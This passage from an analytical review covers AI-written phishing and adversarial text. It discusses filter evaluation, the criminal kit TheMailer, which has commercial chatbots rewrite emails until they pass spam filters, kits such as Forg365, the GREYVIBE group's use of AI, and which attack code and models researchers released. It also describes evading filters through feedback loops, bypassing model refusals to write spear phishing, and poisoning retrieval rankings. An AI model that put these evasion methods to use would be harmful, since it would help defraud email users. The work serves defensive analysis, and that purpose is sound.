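Balance did not remove the problem, however. When Eskandarian and colleagues trained their filters only on real mail, the filters flagged roughly 10% to 39% of honest generated messages, compared with 2% to 11% of honest real ones. The training data contained no generated phishing, so the filters can't have learned to associate a model's style with fraud.

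A likely explanation is that language models write honest emails that sound somewhat like human phishing. Chen, Wu and colleagues used a program to score how strongly each message relied on six persuasion techniques, such as authority, scarcity and friendliness. In human-written mail, phishing scored higher than honest mail on every combination they report. In generated mail, the difference almost disappeared, mostly because the honest messages were more persuasive too. The median friendliness score was 0.70 higher in generated phishing than in human phishing, and 0.81 higher in generated honest mail than in human honest mail.

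### What a fair test needs

A fair test needs both phishing and legitimate emails, each written both by people and by models. If a filter flags legitimate emails equally often whether a person or a model wrote them, it isn't relying on a model's style. Evaluations need to report the false-alarm rate for model-written legitimate emails separately, because an average would hide it.

For *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid*, Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray (2025) had a model write six versions of each of 3,300 real phishing, spam and legitimate emails, which gave 19,800 generated emails. Style is little help in telling the three kinds apart, because the same process produced them all.

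Two general-purpose models were tested without further training. Given only the subject and text, Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 33 phishing emails and labelled 398 honest emails phishing. Qwen 2.5 missed 1,190 phishing emails but labelled only 29 honest emails phishing. Adding sender names, links and attachments to the input reduced Gemini's false alarms from 398 to 215.

That improvement may be partly artificial. The researchers' rules let generated honest emails use real company web addresses but required the phishing emails to use invented or look-alike ones, so a filter could identify some of the phishing from the addresses alone. Using equal numbers of phishing and honest emails would not prevent such shortcuts. If the honest emails in a balanced set never made urgent requests for verification, a filter could do well by flagging every urgent request, but it would then wrongly flag a bank's genuine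 warning.

A developer can also test a filter across generators, by training it on emails from several language models and testing it on emails from a model left out of training. A large drop in performance would mean that the filter had learned the quirks of particular models. A good result would be inconclusive, because text from different language models shares many patterns, and a filter that recognised those patterns could pass this test and still flag every legitimate email written with a model. None of the studies here trained a filter on one generator and tested it on another. The benchmark by Chen, Wu and colleagues comes closest, but its filters were already trained on other data.

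Both checks still rely on generated mail. *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026) is a set of synthetic company emails that people edited and reviewed. It comes with a warning that the emails may still contain patterns from the model that generated them, and that good results on the set don't demonstrate success on real company mail.

Another approach is to train on what an email is trying to get someone to do. Nahmias and colleagues had several language models answer questions about the persuasion in each email and trained a simple classifier on the answers. They trained it only on traditional phishing and honest mail. Eskandarian and colleagues report that the system had an F1 of 91% on 333 generated spear-phishing emails. Cues about intent therefore seem to transfer better than wording.

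Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2025), in *LLM-Powered Intent-Based Categorization of Phishing Emails*, asked models directly whether an email was malicious. GPT-4o mini classified 97 of 100 emails correctly, and a small Qwen model classified 44. The emails came from old public collections that the models may have seen in training. In early trials, the models sometimes recognised emails from Enron's archive of ordinary office mail, which could let them label those emails harmless without judging intent. The researchers removed the obvious cases.

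### Generic fraud and company secrets

Most of the generated phishing in these tests is generic. Kulal and colleagues asked for emails that impersonated brands, and Toth and colleagues varied the length and whether the company named was famous or invented. Eskandarian and colleagues personalised their emails, but not from research on real recipients. The emails in the synthetic collection E-PhishLLM use invented user profiles. Toth and colleagues report that filters trained on older mail lost up to 40 percentage points of accuracy on E-PhishLLM.

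The review lists attacks that retrieve real personal details, including the Instagram study by Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues and the university experiment by Czybik and colleagues. Weinz and colleagues used public information about organisations. When Bethany and colleagues used internal information from the organisation they tested, 9.76% of recipients gave up their login details, compared with 0.21% when the emails used only outside information.

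A filter trained on fake bank warnings has had no examples like those internal emails, and it can't check whether a named project or colleague exists. Chen, Wu and colleagues found no study that compares emails written with no target information, with invented details and with real details under the same conditions, so it is unclear how well invented profiles can replace real ones in training a filter.

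## TheMailer, a criminal kit that rewrites emails the spam filter catches

In November 2026, Varonis Threat Labs, the research team of the security company Varonis, described TheMailer, a kit that criminals advertise for getting emails past spam filters. According to TechRadar's *New AI phishing engine plugs into six chatbots to rewrite blocked scams*, the kit sends a test message and checks whether it reached the inbox or the spam folder. If it landed in spam, a commercial language model rewrites the text and the kit sends it again.

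Buyers run TheMailer themselves and connect it to their own accounts with Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Mistral or DeepSeek, since it has no language model of its own. The seller has advertised it since March 2026. TechRadar names no victims and gives no success rate.

### One bit of feedback

The kit fits the formula $x' = G(x, c, f)$ fairly well. The seed $x$ is a short brief from the criminal, or a genuine business letter that the kit turns into a template for impersonating the sender. The kit uses $c$ for information about how particular email providers filter mail, instead of retrieved passages, so it can prepare a different version for each provider. The feedback $f$ is the folder where the test message landed.

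A rejection gives the model a single bit of information, that the filter caught the email, so the model can't tell whether its revision came closer to passing. Khosrojerdi and colleagues' generator was shown which of its sentences had raised a page most, and Chen's received a written list of suspicious points. TechRadar doesn't mention anything like the stand-in classifier that gave REACT's attacker a score to work with.

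A loop can still succeed by trying often enough. If a filter stops 80% of drafts and each draft's result is independent, five drafts have a 67% chance of getting at least one through, even if the rejections did nothing to improve later drafts. The real chance would be lower because drafts of the same email resemble each other. To find out whether the revisions help, someone would have to compare them with fresh drafts written without feedback.

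The spam filter's verdict is also noisier than in the laboratory. MiniLM's output depends only on a passage's text, but a mail provider can also consider who sent a message, how, and what it links to. A second attempt might reach the inbox because something about the sender changed, and the kit could wrongly attribute the success to the new wording. A message that reaches the criminal's test account may also land in spam for somebody else.

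TheMailer has an advantage over the academic loops because it tests emails against the real target, whereas Khosrojerdi, Chen and Ma, each working with colleagues, attacked systems they had set up themselves. But testing on the real target also exposes the criminal, because the email provider receives every failed draft, in order, at the same few accounts. A provider could look for accounts that keep receiving slightly different versions of one rejected email and block the next version.

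The AI companies also see every request for a revision. They have less evidence of abuse, since a marketer might well ask for the same help with a newsletter that keeps landing in spam. The safety filters that Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues tested caught few phishing requests by default. If one company closes an account, the buyer can switch to another of the six services.

A fraudulent email has to deceive its reader as well as pass the filter. Chen's loop discarded any version that had reverted to the truth, but TechRadar describes no check that a revised email still works as a fraud. A model could get a message into the inbox by removing the urgent request that would have made somebody click. The kit also has an option for removing signs of machine writing. This could help against a filter that has learned a model's style, but the kit's loop has no detector to show whether the signs are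 gone.

The biggest difference from the academic work is that, from the account of it, TheMailer doesn't seem to build a training set from its successful emails or fine-tune a model. Khosrojerdi and colleagues saved their successes, and the same group then trained CRAFT on them. A seller who collected every buyer's drafts, each marked "inbox" or "spam", would have a record of real filters' decisions that none of the phishing studies had. But buyers run the kit themselves, so the seller probably never sees those drafts.

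### What Varonis saw and what the seller promised

TechRadar's headline describes a kit that "constantly evolves until it gets past your spam filter". Most of the evidence for that claim is the seller's description, and TechRadar doesn't report that Varonis ran the rewriting loop against a filter.

Varonis examined a screenshot of a list of 145,133 email addresses, most of them belonging to Japanese businesses and universities. The screenshot doesn't show whether anyone emailed them. The researchers also found references to financial platforms, account warnings and hotel bookings, and to German, French and Russian email services, so the seller evidently has several types of fraud in mind. The advertisement had more than 24,000 views, but these don't show how many people bought the kit, and security researchers read such advertisements too. TechRadar's report includes no response from the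 AI companies whose models the kit uses.

Varonis' *Meet Bluekit* (2026) looks more closely at the writing feature of another kit, which has more than 40 templates for fake websites and an AI assistant. The assistant's drafts had a usable structure but needed editing before a criminal could send them, according to Techzine's *Bluekit combines AI and phishing in a new all-in-one platform*. Bluekit shows that a listed feature can work poorly, though TheMailer may be better, since it came to light seven months later and uses leading commercial models.

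Varonis also sells an email filter. Its *How Interceptor Protects Your Inbox Using AI-Powered Email Security* (2026) describes the new attacks as "virtually impossible for humans — or traditional email security tools — to detect". Varonis therefore has a reason to make criminal software sound formidable, which makes its lukewarm verdict on Bluekit's assistant more believable.

### Feedback in other kits

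TheMailer is one of several such products. Advertisements for an earlier kit, SpamGPT, called it "a game-changer for cybercriminals", according to Security Boulevard's *SpamGPT Amps Up Enterprise Email Security Threats* (2025). Daniel Kelley, a researcher who works with Varonis, recommended filters that recognise the subtle traces of AI-written phishing. TheMailer's seller now offers to remove such traces.

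InboxPrime AI, a kit described by the email security company Abnormal AI, checks a generated email for features that commonly trigger spam filters and suggests corrections before the criminal sends anything. This check is a crude version of the stand-in ranker in PRADA or EMPRA. It reveals nothing to the email provider, but it helps only to the extent that the features it checks match those the real filter looks for.

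ATHR, a kit for telephone fraud, uses people's responses as feedback. Its emails imitate security alerts and contain only a telephone number, and an AI voice agent can answer when the victim calls. The operator can see which emails are working and adjust the others, according to Help Net Security's *AI platform ATHR makes voice phishing a one-person job* (2026). People's responses are better feedback than whether an email lands in the spam folder because they measure what the criminal wants. None of the academic loops has similar data, since collecting it means deceiving people. But a person makes the adjustments in ATHR, so the cycle is slower than an automatic one.

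Maundrill (2026) reported in *New PhaaS Platform Uses AI to Craft Phishing Lures and Mask Malicious* that Athena StealthRoute, another phishing service with an AI feature for writing emails, came to light in October.

The evidence of actual use is stronger for Forg365, a subscription service that targets Microsoft 365 accounts. The email security company ZeroBEC observed attacks that used Forg365 to send emails about business documents and payment approvals, according to The Hacker News' *Forg365 PhaaS Targets Microsoft 365 with Device Code and AitM Session Theft* (2026). The service can generate emails, but ZeroBEC's findings don't establish that a language model wrote the ones in those attacks.

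Forg365 can also draft a reply to a conversation in a mailbox that the criminal has broken into. This is closer to retrieval-conditioned generation than anything in TheMailer, because the model bases its reply on a real private exchange. Internal information made phishing far more effective in the experiment by Bethany and colleagues, and a filter is unlikely to detect a reply that comes from a real account and continues an existing conversation.

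### GREYVIBE's attacks on Ukraine

GREYVIBE is a group whose victims and use of AI are both known. The Finnish security company WithSecure described it in May 2026. The group has attacked Ukrainian military, government, civilian and business targets since at least August 2025. WithSecure concluded that the group's members speak Russian and that their activity suits Russian state interests, but could not establish how the group is connected to the state.

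The group ran at least six spear-phishing campaigns, impersonating a Kyiv city official, an energy company, Ukraine's emergency service and the state agency responsible for secure communications. The emails led to files that installed software for controlling the victim's computer. According to Hassan Nejad in *GREYVIBE*, the targets included a security team at a software supplier to Ukrainian government agencies. The group also built fake websites for Ukrainian adult clubs and used fake female personas on Telegram to send people there. Ukrainian combatants were among the confirmed victims.

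WithSecure found signs that GREYVIBE used ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the image generator Ideogram, apparently to make pictures, build fake websites, write malicious software, and write commands for computers it had already broken into. A model may also have written the group's spear-phishing emails, but WithSecure doesn't report evidence of that, or of any loop that tested messages against a filter. SecurityWeek's *Russia-Linked ‘GreyVibe’ Attackers Use AI to Supercharge Cyberattacks* could give the impression that a model wrote the emails, because it describes the group's first approaches to victims as heavily supported by AI and then turns directly to the spear-phishing emails.

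WithSecure judged that AI let a group of low to moderate skill do more than it otherwise could, but AI also made the group easier to watch. One of the group's programs, which WithSecure thinks a language model helped write, had design flaws that let the researchers follow its activity for a long time. Microsoft (2025) similarly found that AI often leaves new traces that defenders can use. Microsoft had detected a campaign in August 2025 in which the attackers used AI to disguise their attack.

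In ITmedia's Japanese report *国内金融機関のフィッシングテンプレートも 日本の企業や個人が知るべきサイバー脅威のトレンドとは*, from May 2026, Luke McNamara, deputy chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, said that attackers still use AI mostly for research and for solving technical problems. He added that some Chinese espionage groups were automating entire operations. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated a widely discussed technique in which a language model generates a phishing page on the spot for each visitor, but the demonstration was not an attack.

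### How security companies count AI-written phishing

Percentages would be a better guide than individual cases to how common AI-written phishing is, but they depend on how a company decides that a model wrote an email. Sweeping descriptions are even less helpful. For example, "baseline" in the title of ITPro's *'AI-generated phishing became the baseline' for hackers last year* could mean that models write most phishing emails, or only that hackers routinely use them. The article reports a warning from the software company Kaseya that the problem will get worse in 2026.

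In *AI Email Attacks Grew 5x in 2025* (2026), AegisAI reports that AI-generated spear phishing grew from 2.8% to 13.9% of observed phishing, based on a study of more than 20,000 phishing, scam and malware emails. The report is an announcement for a new product and doesn't explain how AegisAI decided that a model had written an email.

Any such detector makes mistakes, and even small error rates matter a lot when the true share of AI-written emails is low. Suppose the detector caught 90% of the AI-written emails and wrongly flagged 2% of the others. The true share would have risen from about 0.9% to 13.5%, a fifteenfold increase instead of a fivefold one. If the detector caught only half of the AI-written emails and wrongly flagged none of the others, the true share at the end would be about 28%. The increase is probably real unless the detector's error rates changed during the year, but "5x"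 is not a reliable measure of its size.

AegisAI also found that AI-written emails evaded traditional filters at nearly double the rate of human-written ones and reached the inbox more than half the time. This may be due to sender authentication rather than wording. Of the AI-written emails that got through, 72.6% passed the standard checks on the sender's identity, often because the criminals had taken over legitimate accounts, and AegisAI observes that better-authenticated emails are more likely to arrive. A fair comparison would require sending both kinds of email from the same accounts.

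Help Net Security's *AI is driving a new kind of phishing at scale* (2026) reports that 76% of the initial malicious links the email security company Cofense saw in 2025 attacks appeared only once across its customers. Cofense credits AI with this variety, but an ordinary program can also make every link unique, and a count of links doesn't show whether AI wrote the emails. Rewriting an email also doesn't change where its link leads, and 94% of those one-off links reused infrastructure that Cofense had seen before, which gives defenders some help.

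### What criminals could take from published research

These reports weaken the argument that criminals got the idea of a feedback loop from academic papers. Chen's loop was public in 2024, well before the first advertisement for TheMailer, so the kit's makers could have borrowed it. But sending yourself a test email and rewording it if it lands in spam is an obvious step, and honest marketers do it too. TechRadar reports no link between the kit and any research.

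A kit that included a file of measured successes, or a fine-tuned model like CRAFT, would be different. A fine-tuned model running on the criminal's own computer would send no requests to an AI company and might need no test messages, so neither the AI company nor the email provider could see the attack being developed. None of the kits described here appears to include such a model.

Criminals copy published work when it contains something they can use directly. In 2026 the security company Rapid7 found a malware operator's publicly accessible server and recovered 1,048 files, including email templates, test notes and records of a live campaign against people in Mexico. The Hacker News' *Exposed Server Reveals AI-Assisted Phishing Toolkit Behind WebDAV Malware Campaign* (2026) reports that the files pointed to the use of an open-source AI coding tool and that much of the documentation read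 like a language model's output.

The operator's main project was to reproduce an attack that another security company, Check Point, had described in a public report the year before. One file still contained an example address copied exactly from that report. The operator then expanded the published technique into 59 variants to test one by one, each with a written theory of why it should work.

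## What the researchers released and what they withheld

The malware operator whose server Rapid7 found was rebuilding an attack from another company's written report. Academic teams often publish much more than a report, and the more they publish, the less work is left for anyone who wants to copy the attack or build a defence against it. Five of the teams described so far have said what they made public. (A prompt is the written instruction that a user gives a language model.)

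| Work | Finished attacks | Prompts | Code | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking dataset | published, with ranks | published | published | none made |
| CRAFT | in the ranking dataset | published | published | published |
| Falsified news | published | in an appendix | published | none made |
| RADAR | a few examples | in an appendix | none announced | none announced |
| REACT | promised | one template | promised | none promised |

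### Finished attacks

The sentences in the Gold and Diamond sets are of little direct use to a spammer, because Qwen3 32B wrote each one for a particular passage and query, and it would do little for any other page. They are valuable as training data, because a model can learn from them to write such sentences or to recognise them. Khosrojerdi and colleagues also give the change in rank for every pair, which helps attackers most because it shows which sentences worked best.

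The 402 false stories from *Real-time Factuality Assessment from Adversarial Feedback* are about events in March 2024, so they are no longer useful to propagandists and are becoming less useful as a test. The code remains useful for both attack and defence, because Chen and colleagues wrote it so that others can repeat the process with news from other dates.

Phishing emails based on a real person's posts are harder to share. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues released no identifying information about the 200 Instagram users whose posts they collected. Without the personal details, such emails would no longer be spear phishing, so the examples that mail filters most lack are also the hardest for researchers to publish.

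### Prompts

Prompts are the easiest item to copy, because they need no programming and work with many models. Ma and colleagues print the prompts for RADAR's generator and for the criticism it receives, so that others can reproduce the work. They acknowledge a "clear dual-use risk", because RADAR's methods could help somebody write more deceptive misinformation. They recommend rate limits, logging and human review for anyone who uses the generator to test defences.

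Those safeguards depend on the person running the system. RADAR's three generators are public models with about four billion parameters each. At two bytes per parameter, each model takes up about 8 gigabytes, which fits on a good gaming computer. Someone who runs the prompts on their own computer can leave out the logging, and no company sees the requests.

Duan and colleagues were more careful with REACT. They print one prompt template but leave out systematically optimised prompts, prompts tuned to particular models, and scripts that would automate the attack, saying they want to avoid a "turnkey evasion recipe". They argue that the template achieves little without the growing pool of samples and the stand-in classifier that chooses between them. This has some support from the students, who rated REACT's rewrites as much more human than a language model's plain ones. Khosrojerdi and colleagues,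 by contrast, used Qwen3 to optimise their prompts and then published them.

Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues gave their prompts and attack framework to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic so that the companies could strengthen their filters. They don't say in their ethics section whether anyone else can get the prompts. They describe in general terms how they got past the models' refusals, but don't give the exact wording.

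Telling the companies resembles the usual way of reporting a software flaw, which is to privately tell whoever can fix it. This approach works only for models that a company runs on its own servers. In a trial of 105 emails per model, the researchers' method succeeded 94.3% of the time with GPT-4, 78.1% with Gemini and 77.1% with Claude, but also 66.7% with Llama 3.3 and 60.0% with Gemma. Llama and Gemma are open models, and their makers cannot add a filter to a copy that somebody has already downloaded.

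### Code and trained models

Someone with the code for a feedback loop can repeat an attack against a target of their choice. A search company could use the loop by Khosrojerdi and colleagues to test a new ranker before launch, and a spammer could use it to attack any ranker that answers enough queries.

Duan and colleagues promise to release REACT's code and datasets once a conference or journal accepts the paper. This promise is hard to reconcile with their decision not to provide an automated attack, because the attacker and the detector train together, and any code that reproduces the training must contain the attack. They could publish only the detector's code and a fixed set of rewrites, but then nobody could check their claim that the attacker and the detector improve together.

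A trained model saves an attacker the most work. Without CRAFT's models, an attacker would have to collect thousands of successful sentences and repeat both stages of training, and skimping on the data makes the attack much weaker. The Llama 3.3 version has 70 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up about 140 gigabytes, which is too much for an ordinary laptop, but an attacker could rent a server to run the model.

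Bigdeli and colleagues say they published the code, models and prompts so that others can reproduce their work. They warn that language models could help spread misinformation through search results and call for better risk assessment. They also point out a more harmful use for CRAFT. An attacker who plants a false document in a retrieval system, as in PoisonedRAG, needs it to rank highly enough for the language model to read it. Many such attacks paste the target question into the document, which looks odd and is easy to detect. Bigdeli and colleagues suggest using CRAFT's sentences instead and expect these to hold up better against defences such as rewording the query or re-sorting the results.

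A defender can also use the released model to generate unlimited new attacks for training a detector. But the defender still has to build the detector, measure its false alarms and install it, while the attacker can use the model's output immediately.

### Testing the case for openness

The strongest evidence for publishing code is the case of RL-MARA, an earlier attack on rankers that combines changes to words, phrases and sentences. Bigdeli and colleagues could not include it in their comparison because its code was not public and its paper gave too little detail to rebuild it faithfully. As a result, readers can't tell whether CRAFT is better than RL-MARA. The case also supports withholding code, because if specialists couldn't rebuild the attack from the paper, most criminals probably couldn't either.

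Published data also lets outsiders check what the original team did not. For example, anyone can sample Gold and count the sentences that break the rule against answering the query.

Chen and colleagues make a further argument, which they take from the Grover paper, that releasing generators is critical for preparing detectors. RADAR offers a partial test, because Ma and colleagues compared it with two simpler ways of training the same detector. In one, a fixed generator wrote 2,500 fakes and the detector trained on them once. In the other, a fixed generator wrote 500 new fakes in each of five rounds, but never received feedback or adapted. These are the ROC-AUC scores on the test stories from Chen's loop, with retrieved evidence:

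| Generator | One file of fakes | New fakes each round | Full RADAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 67.6% | 71.4% | 74.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 71.3% | 68.3% | 75.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 64.1% | 69.9% | 75.6% |

If a team published its fakes but kept its generator private, defenders would be in roughly the situation shown in the first column. The full loop was better by 4 to 11 points, and by 3 to 10 points on the fakes by GPT-5.3 Instant. The smaller gaps could be chance, but the loop did better every time. A finished file of fakes is therefore useful to a defender, but less useful than the means of making new attacks.

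Ma and colleagues made their own training fakes with small public models, so this case does not show that defenders need somebody else's generator. They took the test and its news archive from Chen's release. They found very few other public datasets that combined pairs of real and fake stories with a news archive from the same period. In this case, openness helped the defence mostly by providing a shared test.

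Chen and colleagues also reassure readers that detectors with high-quality retrieval can effectively counter their fakes. This is too optimistic. Under the same bell-curve assumption as the RADAR estimate, GPT-4o with Google results would catch only about 46% of the last-round fakes while wrongly flagging 5% of real stories. They add that the fakes don't usually contain propaganda or hate speech. That is true of the published stories, but a calm report with one wrong fact may be harder to notice than an angry one, and whoever runs the code chooses which stories to falsify.

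Defenders of openness also argue that attackers already have similar tools. For phishing this is partly true, since TheMailer offers criminals a feedback loop. In the ranking studies, CRAFT was hardly better than EMPRA on the easier passages, so its release added little there. But on the harder passages, which are probably closer to the pages a spammer wants to promote, it succeeded nearly twice as often as the best rival. CRAFT's text also looked more natural than EMPRA's, and fewer of its passages failed a spam check.

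### Does a fix exist?

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe argued that AI researchers had borrowed their case for openness from computer security. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers, because the maker can write a patch for users to install. They wrote that nobody can assume the same for AI research. The balance depends partly on whether an adequate defence is possible, and partly on whether attackers would have discovered the method themselves.

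The case for releasing CRAFT is weak by the first of these standards, because Bigdeli and colleagues tested none of their three proposed defences. The spear-phishing requests are closer to a software flaw, because a company can add a written policy to its safety filter in an afternoon. Such a policy greatly improved all three filters that Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues tested, though a company would still need to find out how many legitimate requests the policy blocks.

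Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe had earlier asked how the balance changes as both sides invest more. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), they found that extra investment tends to favour attackers at first and defenders later, both in simple models of ground invasions and in models of cyberattacks on software flaws. A stripped-down version of the software case shows why. Suppose a program has $N$ flaws. The attacker finds each with probability $x$, and the defender independently finds and fixes each with the same probability. The expected number of flaws that the attacker knows about and the defender has not fixed is

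$$N\,x\,(1-x)$$

If a system has 100 flaws and attackers and defenders each find 10% of them independently, attackers will find an average of 9 that defenders miss. That number rises to 25 when each side finds half, then falls to 9 at 90% and about 1 at 99%. Publishing a tool that helps both sides equally would therefore make things worse in a field where people have done little searching, and better in one where the search is nearly complete.

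The ten rounds of training by Zhou and colleagues partly fit the second half of this pattern. The attack's success rate fell steeply as their detector trained, but then stopped falling, and the detector had begun to flag more human writing by mistake. Software is easier to defend because a program has a limited number of flaws, and a good patch removes one for everybody without making the program worse. But a sentence can be reworded in countless ways, and a detector that learns to reject one more wording may also reject honest writers who use it. So the model's prediction that defenders eventually win is probably less accurate for text than for software.

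### GPT-2 and other middle courses

The best-known attempt at a compromise is OpenAI's release of GPT-2, a language model that was unusually fluent for its time. OpenAI announced the model in February 2019 but published only its smallest version, citing the risk of misuse. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. By then OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse and had built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text.

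OpenAI's delay was effective only until August 2019, when two Brown University graduates published their own model of the same size, which they had built by adapting the public code for Grover. OpenAI did use the time to study detection. Holding back CRAFT's models for six months would have helped only if somebody had used that time to build one of the three defences.

Access on request, which the Grover team tried for its largest model, would suit CRAFT better than a delay, since few people other than researchers have a good reason to run a model built to attack search rankings. But the restriction would also have to cover the Diamond set and the training code. Both are already public, so an attacker who was refused the model would need only computing time to train a copy.

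Another option is to publish the detector and keep the generator private, but this gives the attacker a private copy of the target to practise on. REACT's attacker, which needs only a label for each rewrite, makes 768 queries when it has 256 training texts. If the detector were a public service that allowed each user 100 queries a day, collecting those labels would take eight days, and the company could notice the pattern. A downloaded copy has no query limit, and the company can't monitor how it is used.

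Duan and colleagues sensibly recommend rate limits and abuse monitoring for detectors offered as public services. Their advice is also a reason not to publish a detector's parameters, unless the benefit to other researchers outweighs the protection. An attacker with 32 training texts needs only 96 queries, so a limit of 100 a day would not slow the attack. Monitoring would have to catch it, perhaps by flagging a run of rewritten texts from one account.

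### What the rules asked about

Khosrojerdi and colleagues include no statement about misuse, but they do include a section on their own use of AI, as required by ACM, a professional society for computing, and by the 2025 guidelines of CIKM, a conference on information and knowledge management. They state that Qwen3 wrote the adversarial sentences and helped to improve the prompts, and that people wrote the whole paper. The rules did not require them to explain why they were giving the public a tested way to manipulate search results.

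Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues followed the *Menlo Report*, a 2012 guide to ethics in computer research. They cite three of its four principles: respect for persons, beneficence (limiting harm and increasing benefit), and respect for law and the public interest. They don't mention the fourth, justice, which concerns who bears the burdens of research and who benefits. An institutional review board, a committee that protects research participants, approved their test with 70 readers. The participants gave consent, and those who misjudged a malicious email got a short explanation afterwards.

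These protections cover the people who took part, but not those most exposed to a published attack, who will later receive the emails or read the search results without having signed a consent form. The 200 Instagram users are an intermediate case. Their posts were already public, but the paper describes the board's review only for the reader test.
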